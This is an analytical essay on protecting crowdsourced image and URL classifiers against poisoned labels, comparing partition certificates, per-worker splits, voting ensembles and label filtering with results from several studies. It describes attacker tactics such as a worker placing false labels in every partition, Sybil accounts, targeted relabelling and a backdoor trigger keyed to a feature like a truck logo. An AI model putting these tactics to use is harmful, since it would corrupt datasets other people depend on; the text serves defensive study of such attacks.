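### One worker can reach every part

In a crowdsourced dataset, the attacker is usually a worker who supplies many labels, but certificates count labels individually. Suppose 100 workers each label a different 100 of the 10,000 photographs, and the requester divides the photographs into 100 equal parts by a fixed rule. One hostile worker's labels will fall into about 64 of the parts. A worker who can choose tasks and knows the rule can place a false label in every part.

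A 70–30 result is certain to survive only 19 or 20 altered labels, and a unanimous vote at most 50, so neither certificate covers even this one worker, who supplies 100. The attackers in the worked example cast a fifth of all votes, or 2,000 labels. Certifying a prediction against them would take at least 4,000 parts, with two or three photographs in each.

The prediction may still survive, because one or two false labels among 100 may not change a model's vote. A certificate that also analysed the individual models would take this into account. If changing any model's vote took at least six altered labels, a 70–30 result would survive at least 119 altered labels, which is enough to withstand one hostile worker but not two.

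### Dividing the data by worker

The requester could instead assign each worker to one part, so that all their labels train the same model. A hostile worker could then change only one model, however many false labels they supplied. Levine and Feizi's proof should still hold with "worker" in place of "label", although this is an inference from their argument, not a result they tested.

With 100 workers and 100 parts, each worker trains one model. A 70–30 result would survive 19 or 20 hostile workers, who could together supply up to 2,000 false labels. In effect, the workers are voting again, but through models that can vote on photographs the workers never saw. If 20 hostile workers' models all vote for the wrong class, the correct class still wins as long as more than 62.5% of the other 80 models are right. The breakdown formula for a majority vote gives the same limit when 20% of the votes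 are malicious.

The guarantee depends on keeping the parts independent. If workers pick tasks from a shared list, an attacker can take certain photographs and so change which ones the honest workers label. Combining votes from workers in different parts would also let one person affect several models. A requester who wants several votes per photograph could instead put workers into fixed teams and take a majority vote within each team, so that one attacker could affect only their own team's model.

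Sybil accounts remain a problem because the certificate would count each account as a separate worker. If the requester randomly divided 1,000 accounts equally among 100 parts, each model would learn from ten accounts. If 200 of the accounts were hostile, about 89% of the parts would contain at least one of them. No certificate based on counting 100 models' votes can cover more than 50 hostile accounts.

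Dividing by worker also works badly when a few people do most of the labelling. On PhishTank, for example, the 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes in 2007, but with one model per user they would control only 25 of 3,798 models. Most of the other models would have too few examples to learn to recognise phishing sites. Grouping the less active users would give their models more data, but a single hostile user could spoil a whole group's model.

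## Different models trained on the same poisoned labels

In an ordinary voting classifier, every model trains on the whole dataset, including the false labels, whereas in a partition ensemble each false label reaches only one model. The developer hopes that different kinds of model will make different mistakes. The advantage over partitioning is that no model has to learn from a small fraction of the data, which helps when a class is rare.

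A developer might combine logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model. Developers usually do this to balance out the individual weaknesses of models that perform equally well, which was Raschka's reason in *Implementing a Weighted Majority Rule Ensemble Classifier*.

### Hard and soft voting

scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier*, part of a widely used free software library, offers two ways to combine the models. In hard voting, each model names one class and the class with the most votes wins. In soft voting, each model gives every class a probability, and the class with the highest average wins:

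$$\text{prediction}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P_m(c)$$

Here *M* is the number of models, *P*ₘ(*c*) is the probability that model *m* gives to class *c*, and "arg max" means the class with the largest average.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose three models classify a photograph of a truck:

| Model | Probability of a truck | Hard vote |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70% | truck |
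| Nearest neighbours (three of five are trucks) | 60% | truck |
| Decision tree | 0% | car |
| Combined result | 43% on average, so **car** | **truck**, by two votes to one |

A decision tree sorts photographs into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. If it keeps splitting the groups until each contains only one class, its probabilities are always 0% or 100%. A single truck mislabelled as a car can then form its own group, and the tree will give any new truck that falls into that group a 100% probability of being a car. Under soft voting, that wrong prediction can override two models that were right.

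In other cases soft voting does better. If the tree had given the right class a high probability while the other two models leaned slightly the wrong way, soft voting would have been right and hard voting wrong. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) argues for soft voting on the grounds that it takes account of each model's confidence. But that confidence has to be justified. scikit-learn recommends soft voting for well-calibrated models, whose predictions with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. A developer who checks calibration against labels from the same poisoned crowd can't rely on the result.

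### Independent and shared errors

Scattered false labels affect each kind of model differently. With logistic regression, false labels on either side of the flat boundary partly cancel out. A nearest-neighbour model that uses only the closest photograph makes errors near each false label. A decision tree makes errors throughout the group that contains the false label, which may have quite a different shape. A new photograph will often fall where only one of the models makes errors, so the others outvote it.

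How much this helps depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose there are two classes and each of three models is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the formula for worker votes makes the majority right 89.6% of the time, but the same three models could do much better or worse:

| How the errors overlap | Majority right |
|---|---|
| No two models are ever wrong together | 100% |
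| Errors are independent | 89.6% |
| Half of each model's errors are common to all three, the rest independent | 86.9% |
| All three are always wrong together | 80% |
| Exactly two are wrong whenever any is | 70% |

In the last row, each model is wrong on 20% of the photographs, but whenever one model is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too, so the majority is wrong on 30%. A majority vote of three decent models can therefore be less accurate than any one of them. Candel and Naccache (2021), in *Noise-Resilient Ensemble Learning Using Evidence Accumulation*, note that bagging fails to improve accuracy when the models are correlated.

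Deliberate poisoning tends to make different models commit the same errors. If attackers label every white truck as a car, "white trucks are cars" becomes a real pattern in the training data, and any competent model will learn it. Dahme's poisoned sound classifier, for example, classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. If three different models each did this, and their few correct answers were independent, a majority vote would identify only about 0.5% of the trucks correctly. The breakdown share therefore has an equivalent here, since once each model is more likely to be wrong than right about a class, a majority vote of independent models is less accurate than a single model.

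### Random flips on digits and clothes

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared three kinds of model on handwritten digits and on photographs of clothing, each with ten classes. They trained on 8,000 images from each collection and tested on 2,000 with correct labels. Before training, they picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a randomly chosen wrong label.

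The models were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which also draws flat boundaries) and a random forest of 100 decision trees. The next table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Images | Model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
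| Digits | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothes | Linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothes | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

The forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points, while the other two lost up to seven. Its losses follow no clear pattern, and chance could account for most of them, since there were only 2,000 test images and one random seed.

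A random forest is also a voting classifier, but its models are all of the same kind. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the images, with a random selection of pixels available at each split. With the usual sampling method, a false label appears in the training samples of about 63 of the 100 trees, but the trees use different splits and so tend to misclassify different new images. The result therefore supports voting as a defence against scattered errors. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the vote, because the researchers didn't test one tree alone.

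They also did not combine their three models, and a vote among them might have been less accurate than the forest alone. At 20% flipped labels on the digits, at least two of the three would be right on 94.6% of images if their errors were independent, compared with 94.0% for the forest. But the two linear models learn the same kind of boundary and probably share many errors, so they could outvote the forest where it was right.

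An attacker who flips labels at random also wastes most of the effort. When 20% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each digit's correct label still outnumbers each wrong one by 36 to one. With the same 1,600 false labels, the attacker could relabel every 3 and every 8 in the training set, since each digit has about 800 images. Khan and Abusaqer didn't test targeted flips like this.

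### A false pattern that every model learned

They did test another kind of consistent pattern, called a backdoor. They put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0, whatever they showed. Then they added the square to test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the models assigned to class 0.

Every model learned the false rule. With 5% to 20% of the training images altered, the models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of the marked test images to class 0. The forest, which random flips had barely affected, assigned at least 99.2% of them to that class.

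A vote among the three models could hardly have helped. The attack was least successful against logistic regression trained on clothes with 5% of the images altered, where it worked 96.7% of the time. It worked 99.3% of the time against the support vector machine and 99.2% against the forest. Even if the attack's failures had overlapped in the way that most helped the vote, at least two of the three models would have been wrong on 98.5% of the marked images.

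Crowd workers can't add a white square to a photograph, but a group of them could choose a feature that some photographs already have, such as a company logo on the side of a truck, and always give those photographs the same false label. The models might learn such a feature less reliably than a white square that always appears in the same place.

### Malicious web addresses

Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024) report a much worse result for random forests in *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*. They used six datasets of 1,000 web addresses each, some malicious and some harmless, and trained a forest on 79% of each dataset. Randomly flipping 2% to 5% of the training labels (16 to 40 labels) reportedly gave the attack a success rate of 50% to 65%.

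That would mean a few dozen random flips made a nearly perfect classifier about as accurate as a coin toss, which is hard to believe given Khan and Abusaqer's results. The success rate also doesn't rise steadily with the number of flips. On the first dataset, it was 57.6% with 16 false labels and 55.2% with 40. The researchers calculated the success rate from the model's accuracy on a test set with flipped labels. If only a random subset of those test labels was flipped, a score near 50% might reflect the test set more than the forest.

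The paper's training accuracy doesn't show how often the forest misclassified new addresses. That accuracy fell by almost exactly the share of labels flipped, from 100% to about 98% when 2% were false and to about 95% when 5% were. The forest had ignored nearly all the false labels if the researchers scored it against the poisoned set, but had memorised them if they scored it against the true labels.

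The forest was also the model under attack, not the defence. To repair the labels, the researchers compared each address with its nearest neighbours in the original dataset and took a majority vote among the neighbours' labels. This recovered most of the flipped labels, though it flagged 42 addresses in one dataset where only 40 labels were false. But this method requires the original, clean labels, and a developer who has those doesn't need the poisoned ones.

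The malicious addresses in one of the datasets came from PhishTank, so a crowd had labelled them. The researchers treated those labels as correct and added their own errors, so the results don't show how well a forest performs when PhishTank's voters make mistakes or lie.

### Voting or filtering

A developer can also use the models to find items with suspect labels and remove them before training the final model. Smith and Martinez (2016), in *The robustness of majority voting compared to filtering misclassified instances*, compared this with a voting classifier on 54 datasets, using nine learning methods. They relied on the errors already in the datasets and added no false labels.

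The researchers trained all nine models and removed an item from the training data if at least 50%, 70% or 90% of the models disagreed with its label. They then trained a single model on the remaining data. For each dataset, they reported the cut-off that gave the best result, a choice that favoured filtering.

Hard voting by the nine models on unfiltered data still did better, with an average accuracy of 84.4%. The best model trained on filtered data, a neural network, averaged 83.4%, up from 81.7% without filtering. The vote beat it on 33 datasets, lost on 20 and tied on one. Random forests gained relatively little from filtering, rising from 82.3% to 82.9%, which fits their resistance to random flips in the later study.

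Training the nine models on filtered data before they voted was worse than voting alone, with accuracy falling to 83.6%. Smith and Martinez suggest that models differ most in how they treat odd items, so removing those items makes the models more alike and the vote less useful.

Smith and Martinez report that many earlier studies, which added errors artificially, found filtering better than voting once 10% or more of the labels were wrong. Their own data neither confirm nor contradict this. On the nine datasets where they suspected more than 10% of the labels were wrong, the vote scored 67.7% and the best filtered model 68.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also identified suspect labels by how many models disagreed with them, so they counted difficult items as errors.

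In the worked example, seven votes per photograph still leave 10.2% of the labels wrong. If the 10% figure applied to that crowd, filtering would be better for any requester who bought seven votes or fewer.

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, one of the earlier studies, found that filtering significantly improved accuracy on five datasets with up to 30% of labels wrong. They compared a majority filter, which removes an item when most models disagree with its label, with a consensus filter, which removes it only when all of them do. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs have false labels, and three models, each right 80% of the time, make independent errors:

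| Filter | False labels removed | Right labels removed | False labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (two of three) | 896 | 936 | 1.3% |
| Consensus (all three) | 512 | 72 | 5.2% |

The majority filter throws away more good labels than bad ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when data are scarce.

Both filters fail if the models have learned the attackers' pattern, as does relabelling only suspicious items. In Dahme's data, the filters could keep the 48 false labels and remove most of the 134 honest truck clips. Smith and Martinez warn that a filter could remove an entire class when classes are very unequal in size. They add that voting avoids this because it discards nothing.

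### Worker votes and model votes together

None of these studies deliberately flipped the labels that would do the most harm, and none collected several crowd votes per item. A search also found no experiment that combined worker votes with a voting classifier to defend against poisoned labels and varied the number of worker votes.

The closest work deals with honest disagreement between annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two approaches. One trains a single model on the annotators' majority labels. The other trains a separate model on each annotator's labels and takes a majority vote among the models. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) uses both as baselines. The two papers treat these approaches as alternatives, so neither shows what a vote among models adds after a vote among annotators.

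Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, the documentation for a data-cleaning tool, describes how the tool uses both the workers' labels and a trained model's predictions to choose a label for each item. Cleanlab claims that this is more accurate than majority voting or Dawid–Skene, but a model that has learned a false pattern would reinforce the attackers' votes.

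Khan and Abusaqer's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra worker votes would help each kind of model. In the worked example's crowd, going from three votes per item to seven cuts the share of wrong labels from about 19% to 10%. For 8,000 images at five cents a vote, the extra votes cost $1,600. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, cutting random flips from 20% to 10% raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.9 percentage points on digits and 1.8 on clothes. The forest gained 0.4 points on digits and lost 0.4 on clothes, so the extra votes would not have measurably improved it.

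This estimate applies only to scattered errors. Against an attacker who targets trucks, the worker vote matters much more, because every model is trained on the labels it produces. Collecting more votes per item increases the number of votes the attacker needs, but adding more models trained on the same labels doesn't, unless some of them resist the false pattern.
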